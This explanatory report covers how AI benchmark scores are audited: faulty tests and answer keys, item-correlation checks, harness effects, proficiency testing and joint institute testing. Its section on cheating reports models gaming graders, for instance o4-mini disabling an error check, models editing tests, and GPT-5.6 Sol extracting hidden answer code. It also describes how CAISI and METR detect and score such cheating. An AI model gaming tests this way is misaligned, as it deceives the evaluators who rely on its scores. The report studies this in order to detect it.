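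If 10 of an evaluation's 100 tasks have tests like this, a model that correctly solves 80% of both the faulty tasks and the rest will score about 72%. As with a wrong answer key, re-marking with the same tests produces the same score. Anchors don't help either, because the grader's standard hasn't changed. The reviewer has to decide from the task description what would count as a solution before looking at the tests.

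### OpenAI's audits of two coding tests

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to determine whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked the faults they reported.

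They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required specific details that the description left open, as with "get_annotation". In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't mention. For example, one task's tests came from a code change that fixed three bugs, but its description covered only one of them. Another 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, choosing ones that a model often failed, so the 59.4% error rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 problems found to have errors make up 16.4% of the 500. The benchmark's true error rate could be higher, since the audit did not cover the other 362 problems.

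An unexpected pass can be as useful to a reviewer as an unexpected failure. GPT-5.2 solved 31 faulty tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

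OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. It later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter read each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews then examined these 286:

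- AI agents that could run the code investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of all 731.
- Five engineers examined each task and formed their own opinion before seeing the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%, which assumes the filter missed very little. The 445 tasks it did not flag received no deeper review. If 10% of those were also broken, the engineers' total would rise from 249 to about 294, or 40%. The engineers saw only flagged tasks, so their results don't show how often they would have called an unflagged one broken.

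The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which describes one person's audit of the entire set, gives some support to OpenAI's estimate. It reports that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. OpenAI's count also includes tasks that can be solved but whose tests are too lenient. Without the tasks where this was the main fault, the engineers' figure falls from 34.1% to about 25% and the agents' from 27.4% to about 23%.

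According to OpenAI, the best models passed 80.3% of the public tasks. If the engineers were right, only 65.9% of the tasks were sound, so a model with that score must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 14.4% of the set. Lenient tests were the main fault in 9.4% of the set, so the model passed at least another 5% despite some other fault. It may have guessed what the tests checked for or already known the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past code changes.

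OpenAI had a stake in both audits, because finding that tests reject correct solutions excuses its own models' failures. But it also had to admit faults in a benchmark it had created and another it had recommended. The LessWrong author reported the problems to SWE-bench Pro's maintainers and says they did not reply.

### Auditing only the failures

Auditing only failed tasks can make an accurate score inaccurate, even if every correction is right. In this invented example, a test program grades one attempt at each of 100 tasks:

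| | Deserves a pass | Deserves a fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test program: pass | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Test program: fail | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Suppose a model scores 70% on 100 tasks, but ten of its failures should have been passes and ten of its passes should have been failures. The score is still correct because the two kinds of error cancel. A reviewer who examines only the 30 failures will find the ten wrongful ones and raise the score to 80%, which is ten points too high because the ten wrongful passes remain.

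A developer has good reasons to start with the failures, since they show where a model needs work. But if it corrects only its own model's failures, that model's score rises relative to its competitors' scores, because a second model with the same results would stay at 70%. To avoid this, the evaluator has to run the corrected tests on every model's outputs.

The evaluator also has to look for wrongful passes, such as the SWE-bench solutions that pass the tests but that maintainers would not merge. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, the engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, while the agent review did so in 4.1%. An audit that relied on the agents would have missed many of the tasks with lenient tests.

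Reviewing a random sample of the tasks that models usually pass would show how many faulty tasks an audit of failures has missed. For SWE-bench Verified, engineers could review 50 problems chosen at random from the 362 that o3 solved consistently. If they found no faults, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of the 362 problems (about 21) were faulty.

### Wrong answers in FrontierMath and EVMbench

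Answer keys are most difficult to check on the hardest questions. FrontierMath contains original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours to solve, and the most difficult take days. Verifying an answer independently takes about as long. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, therefore used AI to help review it. A May 2026 notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page says that this review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably right.

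After a human review, Epoch AI published a new version in June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of problems. The changelog lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, out of the original 350. The share may have risen from a third because people found errors the AI had missed, or because they also corrected less serious ones.

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's announcements, reports that the corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar. This would be expected if the wrong answer keys had lowered all the models' scores by about the same amount. Anyone who used the original scores to judge the models' mathematical ability would still have underestimated it.

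Epoch AI had little to gain from finding so many errors in its own benchmark, so the 42% is unlikely to be an exaggeration. The number of remaining errors is harder to know, because only 12 of the 338 problems are public and most outsiders therefore can't check the corrections. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

EVMbench, from OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm, tests whether AI agents can find, repair and exploit serious flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Its answer key consists of flaws that people reported in earlier security audits. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, checked the part of the benchmark dated after August 2025, which the models were least likely to have seen in training. It concluded that at least four flaws listed as valid and severe were invalid. An agent scores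 higher on these items if it repeats the human auditors' mistake than if it correctly ignores the supposed flaw.

OpenZeppelin selected the audits by date, which avoids the bias of examining only tasks that models fail. Still, four errors in one part of the benchmark are not enough to estimate an error rate for the whole. OpenZeppelin is independent of OpenAI, but it sells a service that AI agents might replace, so it has a commercial reason to find fault with the benchmark.

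OpenAI may have corrected some of the answer key. When EVMbench came out, Bankless' *OpenAI and Paradigm Introduce 'EVMbench' for AI Agent Benchmarking* reported 120 flaws, and OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) now reports 117. OpenZeppelin disputed four flaws, not three, so the change may be unrelated to its objections.

### Suspect questions in the pattern of answers

Checking every question by hand is too expensive for a benchmark with thousands of them. Exam researchers have long used a cheaper method that needs only a table of which candidates answered which questions correctly. If strong candidates tend to get a question wrong and weak ones get it right, the question or its key may be faulty. This invented example has six models:

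| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the whole test | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 | |
| Question 1 | Right | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 0.83 |
| Question 2 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | −0.68 |

The results for Question 1 are as expected. Question 2 may have a wrong answer key that the weaker models happen to match, so a reviewer would check it first.

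Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to AI in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*. They prove that if a model's average score, the usual summary, captures everything the benchmark measures about the model, the answers must follow a right-or-wrong version of the Rasch model, with terms only for the model's ability and the question's difficulty. Greater ability then raises the chance of success on every question, so success on one question can't correlate negatively with success on another, except by chance. If a question does correlate negatively with the rest, either it is faulty or it measures something different.

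For the main test, Truong and colleagues used the tetrachoric correlation. This statistic assumes that a continuous level of mastery lies behind each right or wrong answer and estimates how closely the levels for two questions are related. They averaged each question's correlations with all the others and gave the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks to reviewers, including doctors and a native Thai speaker. In the best case, 42 of the 50 flagged questions (84%) were faulty.

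That figure measures the share of flags that were right, not how many faulty questions the method missed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid. Even if all 50 flags had been among those 88, they would have covered only 57% of them. The method did lead the reviewer to 16 faulty questions that the earlier review had missed.

In GSM8K, Truong and colleagues found about 30 of the first 100 questions invalid, roughly 28 of them because of grading. In one question about the price of ice cream, the grading program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", although the prices in the question had two decimals. A person re-marking the outputs would notice this kind of error immediately.

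A few faults can greatly change rankings. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest to second place on GSM8K after a revision, although they found only about 5% of the questions invalid. Most models now answer nearly all GSM8K questions correctly, so the few invalid ones can decide the order. On FrontierMath, the differences between models were probably large enough that the corrections did not change the order.

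An outsider can use this method without access to the models or their full outputs, as long as someone publishes the results for each question. Analysing 1,000 questions takes about a minute. But the method needs many different models, since a negative correlation among six could easily be chance. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so each adds less information.

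The method can't flag a question that every model fails, because correlation requires scores that vary. If the key is wrong and no model gives the keyed answer, the question just looks very hard, so reviewers should check such questions separately. The method can also wrongly flag a sound question when a benchmark measures more than one ability. For example, a question about Thai culture might favour models that do poorly on the rest of the test.

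One member of the team acknowledges support from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, among others. An original author of the safety benchmark AIR-Bench also reviewed its flagged questions. That author knew what the questions were meant to measure but had some reason to defend them.

### Searching transcripts for cheating

A model can also pass a task without doing the intended work. The final output may look correct, so a reviewer may have to read the transcript to see how the model produced it. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), distinguish two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the model finds information that gives away the answer, such as by looking up the corrected code online. In grader gaming, it exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring. OpenAI's o4-mini passed one SWE-bench task by disabling the check that reported an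 error instead of fixing the cause.

Cheating of this kind is rare enough to escape a small sample. CAISI therefore had language models read the transcripts of its past evaluations. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how:

1. Each reviewing model receives a rubric listing the known kinds of cheating on that benchmark, with examples of what to count and what to ignore. A general category covers anything new.
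2. It also receives the transcript, the original score and, where available, the intended solution.
3. Three models review each transcript independently. For every suspected case, they give a confidence from 1 to 10, a reason and the numbers of the relevant messages.
4. The tool averages their confidence, and a case counts as detected if the average is at least 5.

People checked every case of successful cheating before CAISI reported it. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with AI reviewers that flag too many cases, because people can remove false alarms but never see the cases that a model misses. When the AI reviewers disagreed, CAISI looked for unclear wording in the rubric. It also kept the human decisions to test later versions of the review tool against them.

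Models cheated successfully in 0.1% to 4.8% of the transcripts, depending on the benchmark and the type of cheating. These are minimum figures, since the tool may have missed some cases. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. For example, some models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but the harness restores the original tests before grading.

An average over all models can hide an effect on one of them. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found that o4-mini successfully gamed the tests on five of 498 tasks, while the other four models did so on none. Those five cases are only 0.2% of all transcripts, but they account for one percentage point of o4-mini's score. On an internal cybersecurity benchmark, several models found unintended solutions to the same few tasks, which suggests that the tasks needed repair.

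CAISI, which is part of NIST, considers a model to have cheated if its result no longer measures what the evaluation was meant to measure, even if the model broke no stated rule. This makes sense for scoring, because a model that copied an answer hasn't shown that it could work it out, but it would be an unfair way to judge the model's conduct. CAISI found that its instructions for one benchmark had never forbidden looking up the answers online, and has since added the rule.

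Researchers can also set tasks that have no honest solution. NIST describes work by Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic that used "impossible" versions of common benchmarks, on which some leading models cheated in most cases. Such tasks work like seed items whose reference mark is always a fail, so any pass points to cheating. They measure how often a model cheats when it can't succeed honestly, and it may cheat much less often on ordinary tasks.

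Transcripts also contain evidence of faulty tasks. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute contributed to, includes a text search for the error message shown when a command doesn't exist. If a task requires a program that someone forgot to install, the model may fail for a reason unrelated to its ability. This search finds the problem without needing a language model to judge the transcript.

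A tool that reads transcripts is a grader, so someone has to check it. CAISI improved its tool while using it on the same transcripts, so the tool may be less accurate on new ones. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) follows a stricter procedure. The researchers developed their tools on one set of transcripts, some with faults they had inserted. They then stopped making changes and compared the tools' results with human judgements on a separate set.

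### METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

After finding the cheating, an evaluator still has to decide how to score it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half of the time. It detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts:

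| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Results can differ widely depending on how cheating is scored. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% (three out of five) if those attempts are left out, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so it is shorter than these tasks under the first rule and longer under the other two.

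METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. This prevents a model from gaining by cheating, but it can underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly but took an available shortcut. Any cheating that METR failed to detect still counts as success, which raises the estimate, so the true figure could be lower than 11.3 hours.

Leaving out the attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others. It also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting the attempts as successes may be reasonable for measuring what the model can achieve by any means, but it doesn't measure the ability to do the software work. It also gives a result far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

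The choice also affects the ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At more than 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

Re-marking the attempts can't show which scoring rule is right, so a reviewer also has to ask why the evaluator chose its rule and whether it did so before seeing the results. An evaluator that could choose afterwards could publish almost any of these numbers while grading every attempt correctly. METR already had a standard rule and published the results under all three rules, so readers can see how much the results depend on the choice.

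METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. Anyone reviewing that conclusion would also have to check how those benchmarks were graded.

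## Comparable scores and proficiency testing

Two scores are comparable if any difference between them comes from the systems and not from the testing. Suppose one evaluator reports 72% for model A and another reports 66% for model B. If the first evaluator's harness adds eight points to any model's score, B is two points better. Evaluators may also count cheating differently, and the rule for counting it largely decided METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol. They also choose the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the company that hosts the model. Re-marking the outputs won't reveal the effects of these choices, because every mark can be correct even when the scores aren't comparable.

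### Prompts, harnesses and providers

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* measures several of these effects. Its simplest case is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four answer choices each. Four popular libraries for running the test use differently worded prompts and default temperatures between 0 and 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. Six points is about 12 questions, and the differences were not statistically significant. Scores varied about as much when the prompt and temperature stayed the same.

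The scaffold matters much more when a model works in many steps. On SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Because the effect varies by model, a reader can't convert scores from one scaffold to another by adding a constant. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold good enough for comparing models, but recommends using leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do.

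An open model's score can depend heavily on which company provides access to it. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on GPQA Diamond through some of 15 providers and below 40% through others. Some providers rejected requests during heavy traffic, and others returned empty answers or cut them off early. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. Under that rule, a model that answers 80% of questions correctly scores 40% if half of its requests fail, so the range partly reflects how reliable the providers were. Epoch AI removes nearly all such errors before it publishes its regular benchmark results. A reviewer of anyone else's results should count the failed requests in the log.

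Scores on the same benchmark can cover different tasks. Because of infrastructure problems, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini. A model that solves 70% of those 477 could score anything from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set.

The number of attempts also changes between releases. According to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, Anthropic has switched between averaging five and ten attempts on GPQA, which affects only the precision of the score. On the mathematics competition AIME, OpenAI went from a majority vote over 64 answers to one over eight, which can change the score itself. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, a majority vote over three attempts is right 65% of the time, and one over nine is right 73% of the time.

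To warn readers of such problems, *Evaluation Cards* (2026) defines a benchmark's comparability as the share of models whose scores agree, within a threshold, across the sources that report them. It found seven sources for MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. A low share is a good reason for caution, but a high share is less informative because the sources may use the same faulty set-up or copy the developer's number.

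### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for the model from the same day. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, in which it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

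The two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The full results separate the two effects:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
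| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Effort made little difference to scores in the Provider Adapter harness but a large difference in the Standard harness, where low effort did worse than none. Readers can therefore compare two Standard scores only if they know the effort level used for each.

ARC Prize treats the Standard result as the one to compare across models because every provider's model uses the same minimal interface. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. With both models in that harness, Astra's lead is 55 points instead of 92.

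OpenAI had objected to ARC Prize's official harness before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and condense its history. The official harness discarded the private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and deploys them that way, so it wants comparisons to use the same settings.

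OpenAI benefits from this recommendation, but the recommendation has merit. An identical harness can handicap one model more than another, and customers will use the model with its memory intact. However, a provider's own harness tests the model together with the provider's software. Comparing two developers this way makes sense only if each model runs in its own developer's harness. ARC Prize now publishes and labels both kinds of results, so readers can pick the comparison they need.

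### Linking two versions of a test

Evaluators replace tasks that have leaked or become too easy, so an old model and a new one may have taken different versions of a test. Exam bodies handle this by keeping some questions in both versions. In this invented example, each version has 100 tasks, of which 20 are common to both:

| | Common tasks solved (of 20) | Other tasks solved (of 80) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
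| Model P, old version | 12 | 58 | 70 |
| Model Q, new version | 15 | 55 | 70 |

The scores are equal, but Q did better on the tasks that both models attempted. A reviewer can estimate Q's score on the old version by using P's results to judge how hard the other old tasks were. P solved 60% of the common tasks and 72.5% of the other old tasks, a gap of 12.5 points. Q solved 75% of the common tasks, so if the gap were the same, Q would solve 87.5% of the other old tasks, or 70 tasks. Adding the 15 common tasks that Q solved gives an estimated score of 85 on the old version.

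A link based on 20 tasks and two models is very weak. Q solved only three more of the common tasks than P, a difference of 15 points. If the two models' results are independent, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 29 points. A usable link needs many more common tasks, or results from many models.

Leaked tasks can completely invalidate the link. Suppose three of the common tasks had been in Q's training data, and Q would otherwise have solved 12. Its estimated score on the old version would then be 12 + 58 = 70, the same as P's, so the three memorised answers would account for its whole 15-point lead.

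The link also fails if the common tasks test something different from the rest. If they are all mathematics and Q is unusually good at mathematics, the calculation overestimates Q on the other tasks. The harness and grader also have to stay the same, since a new grading model could make the common tasks look easier. Correcting a faulty task makes it a different task, so Epoch AI treats the old and corrected versions of FrontierMath as separate tests in the statistical model behind its capabilities index, which covers 59 benchmarks.

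Preventing leaks can leave test rounds with no shared tasks to link their scores. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) describes an ideal test in which every eligible model is tested on the same secret tasks at the same time, and the evaluator then discards the tasks. The paper acknowledges that this makes models from different rounds harder to compare. An evaluator could link the rounds by running a few older models on each new set of tasks, as long as those models are still available unchanged.

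The same idea can connect entirely different benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, using one benchmark to anchor the scale. Changing the anchor hardly affected the estimates, but they still depend on how evaluators produced the scores. If one developer's models always ran in a more favourable harness, that advantage would appear as higher capability in the estimates.

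### How laboratories test one another's results

A more direct way to compare evaluators is to have them all measure the same thing. Laboratories do this in proficiency testing, which accreditation rules often require. An organiser prepares one batch of material, such as water containing lead, sends a portion to every laboratory, and compares the results with an assigned value, its best estimate of the true amount. Each result receives a z-score:

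z = (result − assigned value) / standard deviation for proficiency assessment

The assigned value plays the same role as a reference mark. The standard deviation sets how much disagreement counts as normal in the scheme. ISO (2022), the international standards body, lists several ways to choose the standard deviation in its standard 13528, including expert judgment, experience from earlier rounds, and the spread of results in the current round.

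Suppose several evaluators test the same AI model on the same tasks. The assigned value is 60%, the standard deviation is 3 points, and one evaluator reports 70%. Its z-score is (70 − 60)/3, or 3.3. Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment*, a leaflet from a European network for analytical chemistry, gives the usual limits from ISO 13528:

| Size of z, ignoring the sign | Verdict | Scores in the example |
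|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | Acceptable | 54% to 66% |
| Between 2 and 3 | Warning | Between 51% and 54%, or 66% and 69% |
| 3 or more | Action | 51% or lower, or 69% or higher |

The evaluator that reported 70% would have to find out what went wrong. An unbiased evaluator whose results follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points will still get a warning or worse in about 4.6% of rounds. A single warning is therefore weak evidence of a problem, but repeated warnings in the same direction suggest a bias.

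The verdict depends on how the organiser sets the standard deviation and the assigned value. With a standard deviation of 6 points, the same result has a z of 1.7 and is acceptable. If the organiser calculates the standard deviation from the current round, a group of inconsistent evaluators can make it so large that nearly all of them pass. If the assigned value is based on the participants' own results and most evaluators use the same faulty answer key, the one with the correct key may be the outlier.

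The assigned value is itself an estimate. If its standard uncertainty is more than 0.3 times the standard deviation for proficiency assessment, Eurachem recommends a z′ score, which includes this uncertainty in the denominator. With an uncertainty of 2 points in the example, z′ is 10/√(3² + 2²), or 2.8, so the action signal becomes a warning signal.

A zeta score instead divides the difference by the combined uncertainty of the laboratory's result and the assigned value. It shows whether the laboratory's stated uncertainty is believable. An evaluator that reports 63%, 3 points above the assigned value, with a standard uncertainty of 0.5 points has an acceptable z score of 1.0. If the assigned value has the same uncertainty, the evaluator's zeta score is 3/√(0.5² + 0.5²), or 4.2, so either its result is inaccurate or its stated uncertainty is too small.

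### An equivalent for AI evaluators

Evaluators could test grading alone by marking the same frozen transcripts. The organiser would collect perhaps 300 transcripts, have experts mark them independently, and send every evaluator the unmarked transcripts with the same task descriptions and scoring rules. Each evaluator would then use its normal grader. Because the outputs would be identical, any difference in pass rates would come from the grading. ISO notes that the procedures in its standard also apply to expert judgements that can be compared objectively with a reference value.

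Wrongful passes and wrongful fails can cancel out in a pass rate, so the organiser should report the two kinds of error separately, in addition to a z-score.

A test of the whole procedure would give every evaluator the same tasks and access to the same fixed version of a model. Each would run the model in its own harness, grade the outputs and report a score. A reference evaluator would supply the assigned value and would have to repeat the tasks enough times to make that value precise. Under Eurachem's 0.3 rule, if the standard deviation is 3 points, the uncertainty of the assigned value should be at most 0.9 points. For a pass rate near 60%, this takes up to about 3,000 attempts, such as ten attempts at each of 300 tasks.

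Testing grading separately from the whole procedure helps to locate a fault. An evaluator with a z-score of 0.3 for grading and 3.3 for the whole procedure probably has a problem with its harness or provider. The organiser must also specify whether evaluators should follow a prescribed procedure or get the best performance they can. If they are meant to get the best performance, a high score may come from better prompts rather than a mistake.

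### Joint tests by national institutes

Government AI institutes have come close to running such a test. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the open model Llama 3.1 405B on the same benchmarks. International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports the results:

| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD2.0 (F1) | Prompts on SQuAD2.0 |
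|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later 96.2 | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 | Step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

The three institutes' scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, first differed by up to 6.5 points, although all three gave the model eight worked examples. They shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and found that the gap came from differences in how their programs extracted the final answer and in how long the model's reasoning could be. With the US result as the assigned value and a standard deviation of 2 points (both chosen only for illustration), Singapore's z-score went from −3.3 to −0.1 after the correction.

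A formal proficiency test would score Singapore on the 89.9%, because it would have reported that number on its own. The corrected result shows that sharing logs is a good way to find faults, but it isn't independent evidence of agreement. Institutes that look for errors until their numbers match may stop while they still have an error in common.

The institutes deliberately used different prompts on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, to see how much the prompts mattered. The US institute also spent extra time improving its own. The 9.4-point range in F1, which combines how much of an answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it contains, therefore doesn't mean that anyone made a mistake. A z-score would have flagged the institutes for using different prompts.

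*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger exercise that followed, with participants from eight countries and the European Commission. It had two parts. In the cybersecurity part, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia agreed on a baseline for two open models: a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt and the same tools. Each then varied different settings, so the design measures the effect of settings more than differences between institutes. Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect on success, and doubling the token limit added almost no successes.

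The published accounts disagree about the effect of temperature. In the full report, higher temperatures reduced Model E's success rate and left Model F's unchanged. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that Model F's accuracy fell instead. A reader would need the underlying results to tell which account is right.

The same summary reports that the models ran into faults in the test environment, such as missing files, on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable by other means, but the scores may be too low. Reading the transcripts revealed this problem. Close agreement between institutes using the same environment would not have revealed it, because they would all have had the same faults.

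For the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore ran the tests and other institutes marked the transcripts in their own languages. Two models also graded the transcripts. One disagreed with the human marks on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Different people marked each language, so differences in human marking may explain part of each range. Some annotators marked difficult cases as impossible to classify, while others chose pass or fail. The disagreement rate leaves out unclassified cases. For example, 40 disagreements on 156 tasks give a rate of 26%, but if an annotator leaves 30 hard cases unclassified and those include 20 of the disagreements, the rate falls to 16%.

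The English transcripts came closest to the proposed test of grading, because Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's marks on them. If all the institutes marked the same English transcripts blind before marking those in their own languages, the results would show how strict each group of annotators is.

The Singapore and Korea institutes later tested the whole procedure differently, as *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes. Both institutes gave three agents the same 12 office and customer-service tasks. They agreed on the scenarios and the main features of the scaffold, but each built its own test environment to see whether the differences affected the findings. In the Korean version, the agent had to call a tool to ask the simulated user a question, while Singapore's scaffold alternated between the agent and the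 user.

If two independent set-ups lead to the same conclusion, that conclusion is less likely to result from a fault in one of them. If they disagree, the cause may be hard to find because the set-ups differ in so many ways. The scoring could also account for part of a difference, because it leaves out safety criteria that an agent never reaches. Suppose an agent gets stuck early in one environment, where it reaches four of ten criteria and meets all four. In the other, it reaches all ten and meets seven. It scores 100% for safety in the first and 70% in the second, although it may have behaved the same way on the four criteria it reached in both. Baek and colleagues therefore also track how often criteria don't apply.

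A single outside evaluator can also check developers' own scores. Epoch AI compares the GPQA Diamond scores that developers report with scores from its own runs, which it treats as a strong estimate of the true accuracy, and the two match. That is reassuring for a simple multiple-choice test, but it doesn't show that developers' scores would match independent runs on SWE-bench Verified, where the scaffold matters much more.

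### Special care with known samples

A laboratory that recognises a proficiency test sample may take special care with it. It might assign its best analyst, repeat the measurement and discard a result that looks odd. The z-score then measures the laboratory's best work, and customers may receive worse. Laboratories might also compare results before they report them. Thompson (2006), a protocol for proficiency testing in chemistry, has a section on collusion and falsified results.

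An AI evaluator could do the same by having senior staff read every test transcript, even though it normally relies on a grading model. It could also look up other evaluators' scores for a public benchmark and search for errors only if its own score differs. Even an honest evaluator may be tempted to check an unexpected result more carefully than an expected one.

The usual reply is to use blind samples. An ordinary customer submits the test material as routine work, and the laboratory doesn't know that anyone will compare its result with an assigned value. For grading, the customer can mix the frozen transcripts into a normal job, much as exam boards do with seeds. For the whole procedure, the customer can order an evaluation of a familiar model under an unfamiliar name. If the evaluator's z-score is 0.5 on announced tests and 2.5 on blind ones, its routine work is less accurate than the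 work it does when it knows it is being tested.

A model is harder to disguise than a water sample, because its answers may include its real name or the evaluator may recognise its style. The organiser also needs an assigned value for whatever tasks the evaluator chooses to run. The organiser could avoid needing one by submitting the same model twice under different names. A large difference between the two scores would reveal inconsistent work, but this check would miss a bias that affected both scores equally.

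Some recent projects use the word "blind" for a different safeguard. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a US government service, launched in July 2026, that tests models on hidden datasets with common metrics and scoring. The hidden datasets stop developers from training on the test data, and the common metrics and scoring put every model through the same procedure, but neither checks whether that procedure is right. Google DeepMind has also begun to try secure methods. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents cryptographically secure environments as a way to build trust in proprietary benchmarks.

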